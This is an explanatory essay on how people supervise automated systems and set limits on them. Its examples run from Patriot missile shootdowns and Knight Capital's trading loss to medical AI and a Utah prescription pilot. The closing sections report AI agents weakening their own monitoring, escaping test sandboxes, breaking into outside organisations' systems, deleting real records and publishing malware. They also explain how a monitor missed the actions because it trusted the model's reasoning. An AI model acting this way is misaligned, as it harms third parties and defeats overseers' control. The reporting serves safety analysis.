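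Automation can also hide the early signs of a failure. If someone leaves a window open in the house with the thermostat, the boiler runs longer and the room stays at 20 °C. The owner sees a normal temperature on the phone until a night so cold that the boiler can't keep up. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect unusual changes of this kind and to fail in obvious ways.

A supervisor also needs time to understand what is happening. In manually run plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information.

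Bainbridge also saw something contradictory in asking a person to check decisions that engineers gave to a computer because it makes them better than a person does. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it's unclear how it could be good enough to correct them. This goes a little too far, because checking a result can be easier than producing it. A passenger who couldn't plot a course can still see that the ship is heading for rocks. But the argument does apply when the only way to check the computer is to redo its work.

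Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever the cost, for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people recover when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice, and then had it fail. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The most likely cause was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and how much control they had kept made a large difference. Human-factors researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop" problem.

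### What extra automation gains and costs

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the results rose with every step up in automation, −1 means they fell with every step, and 0 means they showed no consistent direction.

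| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help when it worked normally and to hurt when it failed. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance and was inconsistent across experiments.

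The trade-off was much steeper where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the digoxin example, the first kind of software flags low potassium and the second chooses a new dose. In the six experiments that made this change, the score was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from six experiments at most, so its exact size means little. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a person who still has to choose the action must keep thinking about the situation.

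Most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. The systems in the experiments also broke down completely, so people had to do the task by hand. In real accidents, the system is often wrong while it keeps running normally, which is harder for supervisors to recognise.

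### How Patriot batteries came to run automatically

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic firing logic to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, learned this from one of the contractor's engineers. In a nuclear war, shooting down the wrong object would have mattered less than missing a warhead. But the Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew. Its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence a decision.

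At first the Army told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. Then, in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. The war left the Army impressed with automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about relying on it, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that field tests had also shown the Army that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training, which consisted largely of drills, didn't cover what the developers knew about it.

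### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them.

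The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for such missiles, based on the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply. Its equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

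The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This made it harder to consult somebody with a wider view of the sky in that time. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew fired, though the British investigators thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. To the crew, waiting would have meant risking that the missile on the screen was real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

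According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so they may have been in the loop for the shot in the strict sense. Either way, they had noticed the object and were quick enough, but they had no way to find out within a minute that the label on the screen was wrong.

### The Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

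On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and its command centre also recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. According to the official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

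According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the Hornets, died.

The sources disagree on two points. The official summary says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but Hawley says nobody meant to fire. Since readying the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire, investigators may have recorded it as one. The summary also says the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says interference created a false track where there was nothing, and that the Patriot's missile, searching for a target with its own seeker, found the Hornet nearby. If that's right, the agreement between the batteries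 may have been weak evidence that the track was real, because the same interference could have misled them all.

The standby arrangement was a poor safeguard even apart from the interference, because it combined two decisions, getting ready and opening fire, in one step. An officer could give the order that removed the last barrier while believing another remained.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. By then the missile was flying towards something that two batteries and a command centre had identified as hostile, and to abort it the officer would have had to conclude within moments that all three were wrong.

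### What the Patriot accidents say about supervision

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine real missiles with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The units fired by mistake on about one in 20,000 of those flights, but real missiles were so rare that 18% of the engagements were mistakes. This is the same base-rate problem as with the hospital alerts, and here the crew has a minute to decide and fears for its own life.

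The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also blamed weak links between the different air defences and the poor performance of the electronic identification system, which training exercises had already revealed. Operators would therefore have needed better information as well as more control.

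Tighter control can leave troops undefended, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for permission to fire. After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in the campaign, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots had to stop.

The Army later began using situations like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming really proficient. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but developers and users thought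 "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had far more time to notice its error than the Patriot crews did. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders to US stock exchanges, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains how this happened.

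Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' parent orders into child orders and send them to the market. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares it had bought or sold and stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counting to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. If Power Peg were turned on again, it would keep sending child orders without end.

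In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code replaced Power Peg, an old trading function, and reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, Knight's order router, but missed the eighth. Feldman notes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that no other technician checked the work.

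From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so anyone who read and understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the eighth server. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

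When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling. Knight had a screen that showed the positions it was accumulating, but the screen raised no alarm and didn't display the limits, so a person had to know them and notice that the firm had exceeded them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, so it was least accurate when Knight needed it.

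Staff soon realised that something was badly wrong but did not know what. Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old function, and orders with the flag were still coming in, so all eight servers could now run Power Peg.

In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS made over four million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second, and left Knight holding billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Knight had already merged with another trading firm, Getco, when it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015).

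The engineers' guess was reasonable, because the new code had gone live that morning and removing the latest change is usually a good first step. But stopping a system, unlike repairing it, doesn't require a correct diagnosis. Knight could have cut SMARS off from the exchanges as soon as the trades looked wrong, even if nobody there knew about Power Peg. The firm would then have failed to carry out its customers' orders for a while, and a manager who did this over a trivial fault might have had to justify it. A written procedure for such incidents would have made the choice easier, but Knight had none. It also lacked adequate automatic safeguards, including limits that could have blocked the orders.

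### Five seconds to raise the alarm

To help firms notice problems quickly, a 2017 European Commission regulation requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to monitor all of that trading in real time for signs of disorder whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, as must the firm's risk staff or another independent control function. The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders in an emergency.

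A second observer is useful because the trader may have made the mistake, as at Citigroup. A risk officer who hadn't typed the order would have had no reason to think the total was right.

The five-second limit would have solved the problem of Knight's unread emails if someone had been watching for the alerts. But it covers only t_notice. At Knight's average rate, the software would have made about 7,400 trades before the alert appeared, and another 90,000 if a trader then spent a minute understanding the problem and deciding what to do. Stopping it then would still have been far better than letting it run for 45 minutes.

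The regulation also does not help if a firm sets its alerts badly. An algorithm that loses money slowly might never trigger an alert, and people who see too many alerts would learn to ignore them, as doctors do.

### Interrupting an AI agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from about 5% after ten sessions to around 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, an online wiki about AI.

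These two changes are consistent with each other. Users who approve every command seldom need to interrupt the agent because they can correct it by refusing a command, but users who let it run have to interrupt it. With experience, people seem to move from being in the loop to being on it, and the higher rate of interruptions suggests that at least some of them are still watching.

This is weaker evidence of good supervision than it may sound. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the increase in interventions as small compared with the increase in freedom. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, because those who disliked the agent had presumably given up long before. And users may interrupt because they have changed their mind or got tired of waiting, rather than because they have caught an error. Measuring how well interruption works would require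 knowing how many harmful actions users missed.

Supervision by a person who can override probably works best against errors that develop slowly. A user might see the agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, or trying the same failed repair for the fifth time. Stopping it after three minutes prevents most of the wasted work, and the user can usually restore the earlier version of the files. Half of the agent's turns (the work it does before handing back to the user) last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can easily stay and watch.

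The longest turns, by contrast, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, measured at the 99.9th percentile. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes. If an agent runs 200 commands in that time and the user checks every five minutes, about 22 commands will run between checks. The agent could delete a database and run 20 more commands before the user notices.

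Supervision also works only while the supervisor can see what the system is doing. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

More users now supervise this way by default. In October Anthropic announced that an automated check, already used in Claude Code, would replace approval of each action in most of its Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when an action is blocked, Claude looks for another route. Testers in the company's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command, so users lose little protection by giving up approvals. But they also lose a routine that made them look at what the agent was doing, and may be slower to understand a problem when they have to step in.

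### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor may understand what has gone wrong and still be unable to fix it. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. When operators take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, and the task requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the first generation of supervisors was relying on skills learned under manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

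*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) found signs that doctors who regularly use AI may become less skilled at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors there still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

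Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months is a surprisingly short time for their skill to fade. They may have got used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively. But this was an observational study, so something else could also have changed. The two groups of patients differed, or might have differed, in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period. A randomised trial would be needed to settle the cause, and a further study to find out whether the doctors recover after some practice.

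If the effect is real, it weakens doctors' supervision of the AI. Patients depend on doctors to find the growths that the AI misses, which requires the same unaided searching that the study measured.

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them a simulator. A clinic could likewise schedule some examinations without AI. Patients in those sessions might miss out on a better examination, so doctors would have to weigh that small loss against their own ability to cope later. Simulators avoid that problem, but nobody can program one with a fault that nobody has thought of. For such faults, Bainbridge recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies. Operators of the best automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice at work.

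### Software that watches the clinician

In a different arrangement, the machine does the continuous monitoring. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a program that uses an OpenAI model. The clinician examines the patient, makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. The software reads the notes in the background and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one that the clinician has to look at. The clinician can still reject its advice.

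*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had AI decision-support software with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the software. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups, so it is uncertain how much the avoided errors mattered to their health.

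This division of work suits both the software and the clinician better than the usual one. Software can read records for more than half an hour without losing concentration. The clinician has just examined the patient, so they don't need time to catch up when a red light appears. They also know things that aren't in the notes, and this kind of outside knowledge made Petrov's judgement valuable.

Clinicians still have to respond to the warnings. Early on, they left many red alerts unresolved, and the software made a clear difference only after Penda's managers coached staff and tracked how they used it. A green light could also wrongly reassure a clinician, much as radiologists overlooked cancers that an AI had failed to mark.

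The clinicians with AI Consult came to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it. In Poland, doctors seemed to get worse when working without their AI. The difference may be because Penda's clinicians had to reach their own conclusion before the software commented on it, while the Polish doctors saw the AI's marks as they searched.

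## Operation without a person, inside preset limits

A system that runs with nobody watching still follows decisions people made earlier. They tested it, chose its tasks, and limited how much it may do, where and for how long, and what it may access. The heating installer capped the target temperature at 24 °C and the boiler's running time at six hours a day, and both caps apply even while the owner is asleep on a plane.

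Suppose a draught again makes the thermometer read 12 °C when the house is already at 22 °C. The first cap doesn't help, because it allows a target of 20 °C and the boiler keeps running until the thermometer reads that. The second cap does help, because it relies on a clock instead of the thermometer. The installer didn't need to foresee draughts, only that the boiler might run too long. But if an electrician disconnects the timer during a repair and forgets to reconnect it, the boiler will run until the fuel is gone. Limits on weapons, trading, medicine and AI agents likewise protect only against the kinds of harm their designers foresaw, and only if the limits are in force.

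### Checks on an order before it reaches the market

Trading limits are the easiest to state because most of them are numbers. An investor who isn't a member of an exchange sends orders through a broker who is. Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's name without checking them, which traders called naked access. The SEC ended this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. In the EU, Article 15 of RTS 6, which also sets the five-second deadline for alerts, requires similar checks from firms that trade by algorithm.

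| Check | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Article 15 of RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Reject orders outside set price bounds | Block or cancel orders outside a price range for each instrument |
| Size | Reject orders that are too large | Cap both the value of an order and its number of shares |
| Credit | Block orders that take a customer or the broker past a preset total | Set market and credit limits to suit the firm's capital and strategy |
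| Repetition | Reject orders that look like duplicates | Cap the number of messages, and disable a system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on |
| Permission | Let only authorised people and accounts trade | Block traders who lack permission for an instrument |

Suppose a share trades at $50. A broker might accept prices within 5% of that, orders of up to $500,000, and a credit limit of $20 million for one customer. A faulty algorithm starts sending orders to buy 9,000 shares at $50, worth $450,000 each. Every order passes the checks on price and size. The 45th would take the total to $20.25 million, so the broker's system rejects it. The credit limit caps how much the algorithm can buy, whether the orders take an hour or a second, but it doesn't prevent the error. It also works only if the system enforces it automatically. Knight Capital had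 a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it.

Choosing limits is harder than checking orders against them. A broker with one client who occasionally buys $50 million of shares needs a size limit above $50 million for that client. If the same limit applies to everyone, it won't block the order when a smaller client types $40 million instead of $40,000. Firms can set separate limits for each client, trader or instrument, but then they have to keep them all up to date.

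Limits sometimes block genuine orders. Article 15 lets a firm send such an order anyway, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The Citigroup trader, by contrast, could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, without anyone else's approval.

The SEC's rule requires brokers to keep the checks under their "direct and exclusive control", except for some regulatory checks when the customer is also a registered broker. Checks slightly delay every order, so a customer who competes on speed benefits from loosening them, but the broker may have to cover the trades if the customer can't pay. A check inside the customer's software could also fail along with that software. Brokers may buy the checking software from someone else, but they can't let the customer control the settings. The broker's chief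 executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Before using an algorithm, EU firms must also test it away from the live market and set limits on the number of instruments and markets it trades in, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up. These limits are sensible because the tests may have missed something.

### Weapons confined to a time and an area

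Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies the same idea to the use of force. It requires a weapon to stay within the intended time and area. If the weapon can't, it must stop or request more input, and without a working radio link it has to stop.

Suppose a commander allows a drone to search a valley for 40 minutes. Before each attack, the drone's software would check that the drone was inside the valley and that the time had not run out. But the position could be wrong, because armies routinely jam or fake satellite navigation signals. If its navigation were three kilometres off, the drone could hit a truck in the next village while its software placed the truck inside the valley. The department tells designers to protect weapons against interference, and officials to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for further tests.

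A time limit also matters because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Suppose buses cross the valley at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one crosses during a search of t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/120)

which is about 8% for a ten-minute search and 63% for a two-hour one. The commander who looked at the valley and saw no buses made a good decision for the first few minutes and a poor one for the second hour.

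Tan notes that the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Its crew programs it before launch with a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. It can then circle for hours and dive into a radar that transmits a matching signal, without anyone selecting that particular radar.

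The Harpy's limits are fairly tight. It ignores trucks, houses and people, since none of them transmits like an air-defence radar, and it eventually runs out of fuel. But a radar signal doesn't reveal what stands next to the antenna. If an enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital after the launch, the Harpy can attack the radar without breaking any of the limits its crew set.

Less is known about the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before it strikes. According to Tan, its sensors and software let it operate where jamming cuts off radio control, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and engage targets without an operator.

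It is well established that the drone exists and has been used, but less certain that it can choose targets, because the main account comes from a country at war with Russia. Ukrainian intelligence has also published details of parts from recovered drones, including a small computer suited to image recognition. The computer shows that the drone could run the necessary software, but not how often it has struck a target that no person picked, or what limits the Russian crews set. A similar dispute followed the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous there, which its manufacturer denied.

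Some limits exist only as orders to the crew. Tan observes that militaries now field some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although the machines could do more. A commander can lift such a limit in a moment, perhaps for a good reason, such as to stop an attack that would otherwise overwhelm the defenders. An inspector who examined the weapon afterwards might find no sign that the limit had been lifted.

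### Screening for diabetic eye disease

A medical regulator can sometimes approve a system's decisions in advance by testing how often they are right. The best-known example is software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Early treatment works well, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen them in ordinary clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing a specialist or coming back in a year, without a doctor having to read the photographs first.

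The trial behind this decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The researchers had clinic staff with no experience of eye photography take the photographs after a few hours of training, because an ordinary clinic wouldn't have an eye photographer. A specialist reading centre separately assessed more detailed images of the same eyes. The researchers had set minimum scores beforehand of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. The software scored 87.2% and 90.7%, and it gave a result for 96% of patients. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, also founded the company that made the software, but the reading centre's assessment and the fixed targets left little room for bias in its favour.

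At those rates, if the software screened 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the disease, it would find 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also send about 84 healthy people to a specialist, and they would each lose an afternoon. The 13 missed patients are worse off, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the software tells them to return in a year, so most of them get another chance at diagnosis before they lose any sight. This makes the task much better suited to unsupervised operation than deciding whether a patient with chest pain can go home.

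The FDA authorised the software only as it was tested, for use with a particular camera on adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software checks for only one disease, so a patient with a clear result could wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy. A specialist who examined the same eyes might notice a tumour or signs of glaucoma.

The FDA has since authorised other companies' systems for the same purpose, and in 2021 American clinics got a separate billing code for such screening. Use still grew slowly. By mid-2023 the screening was one of only two kinds of medical AI with more than 10,000 insurance claims in a large US database, but that is a small number for a country with some 38 million diabetics.

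### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system to extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

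*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in a medical policy journal, reports that the list contains 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system also checks the patient's identity, looks for reasons the drug might be unsafe, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician, as Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported at the launch.

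The state planned to withdraw human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, before a third phase begins. Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, says pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor.

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, reports in *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%.

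Out of every 100 requests, the system was ready to renew six or seven that a doctor would have held back. Those renewals weren't necessarily dangerous, since most patients whose doctor orders another blood test turn out to be fine. But in the second phase, patients could receive the drugs in such cases before any doctor reviewed the request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the figures come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small sample, and the state has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase at that time, with "doctors in the loop", as Doctronic's Matt Pavelle put it.

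Even a perfect first phase would say little about rare errors. If doctors check n renewals and find no dangerous one, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as about 3/n. This comes from asking which error rate p would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With one renewal per patient, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors is 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. At 0.24%, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make 240 dangerous errors. The real rate may be far lower, but a pilot of this size can't establish that.

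The evidence that first impressed the state was about urgent care rather than prescription renewal. In a study that Doctronic released in July 2025, the AI reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care video consultations and chose a compatible treatment in 99% (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Diagnosing a new complaint is in many ways harder than renewing an old prescription. However, the main danger in a renewal is that something about the patient has changed since the last visit, and the study didn't test whether the AI would find that out.

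A drug list can't deal with this danger either. Some common blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus, so a renewal that was safe in January may be harmful in June if the patient has become pregnant. The software has to ask about pregnancy or find it in the patient's record. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered whether to require the pilot to have access to patients' health records. They compared the benefits with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also renew a drug without opening the full record.

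Utah's medical licensing officials also complained that the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The state had agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. The contract therefore partly replaces the professional rules that a doctor would have to follow, and the officials who normally apply those rules felt that they had no say in it.

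### What an AI agent can reach

The company with the storage problem could let its agent read the backup folder but delete files only from a temporary folder, and no more than 50 gigabytes a day. If the operating system enforces these limits, the agent can't exceed them, whatever it plans, but if they appear only in its instructions, they depend on the agent following them. In either case, the agent could still delete a contract whose only copy somebody left in the temporary folder.

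For riskier work, developers put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep it from affecting anything outside. AI companies use sandboxes to measure how well their models can attack computer systems. Because the safeguards that normally block such attacks would hide what the models can do, the companies remove them for these tests and rely heavily on the sandbox's isolation to prevent harm.

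In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident in runs its first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million records without finding another as serious.

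Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude hadn't needed to break out. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew about this. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machines. The instructions didn't name any systems as out of bounds, presumably because nobody thought the models could reach anything else.

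### The four incidents

The earliest dates from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not complete the exercise. It tried to abort the task, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. According to Anthropic, it tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other routes, broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

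In another exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted some records. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside systems and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, and the model carried on in most of the replays, so the stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July.

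Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. PyPI removed the software within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Early in the run, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

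Two limits unrelated to the internet did work. The Opus 4.6 run ended when the model used up its text allowance, and the Mythos 5 run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing a second malicious package. Like the cap on the boiler's hours, these limits stopped a fault that nobody had foreseen, but they stopped it late, after runs lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

Nobody noticed in the meantime. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of its test records afterwards, and the first two affected organisations it reached hadn't detected anything either.

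### Limits in words

In July, Anthropic first gave a mainly operational explanation, that the models had attacked real systems because the company had told them everything was simulated. In September it withdrew part of this explanation. Its researchers now thought the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly.

They tested this by replaying parts of the runs with small changes. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, they added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated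 way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only harmless reading of pages. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

These results support Anthropic's later view, but they don't excuse the people who set up the tests. A false statement about the internet gave the models a ready explanation for everything odd they met, and a plain instruction to leave other systems alone might have prevented at least some of the attacks. The instruction has to be recent, though. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only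 40% if it had taken three more turns since. In a run as long as the real one, which had almost 1,900 actions, an instruction could easily lose its effect.

The same faulty reasoning could mislead a second safeguard. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the program flagged only about 1% of the actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Like the nurse's barcode scan, the program had checked actions against the source of the mistake.

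Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default, confirm before every test that it is cut off, make sure the task can be solved, and state what the model may and may not touch. Anthropic wants them to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims like "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

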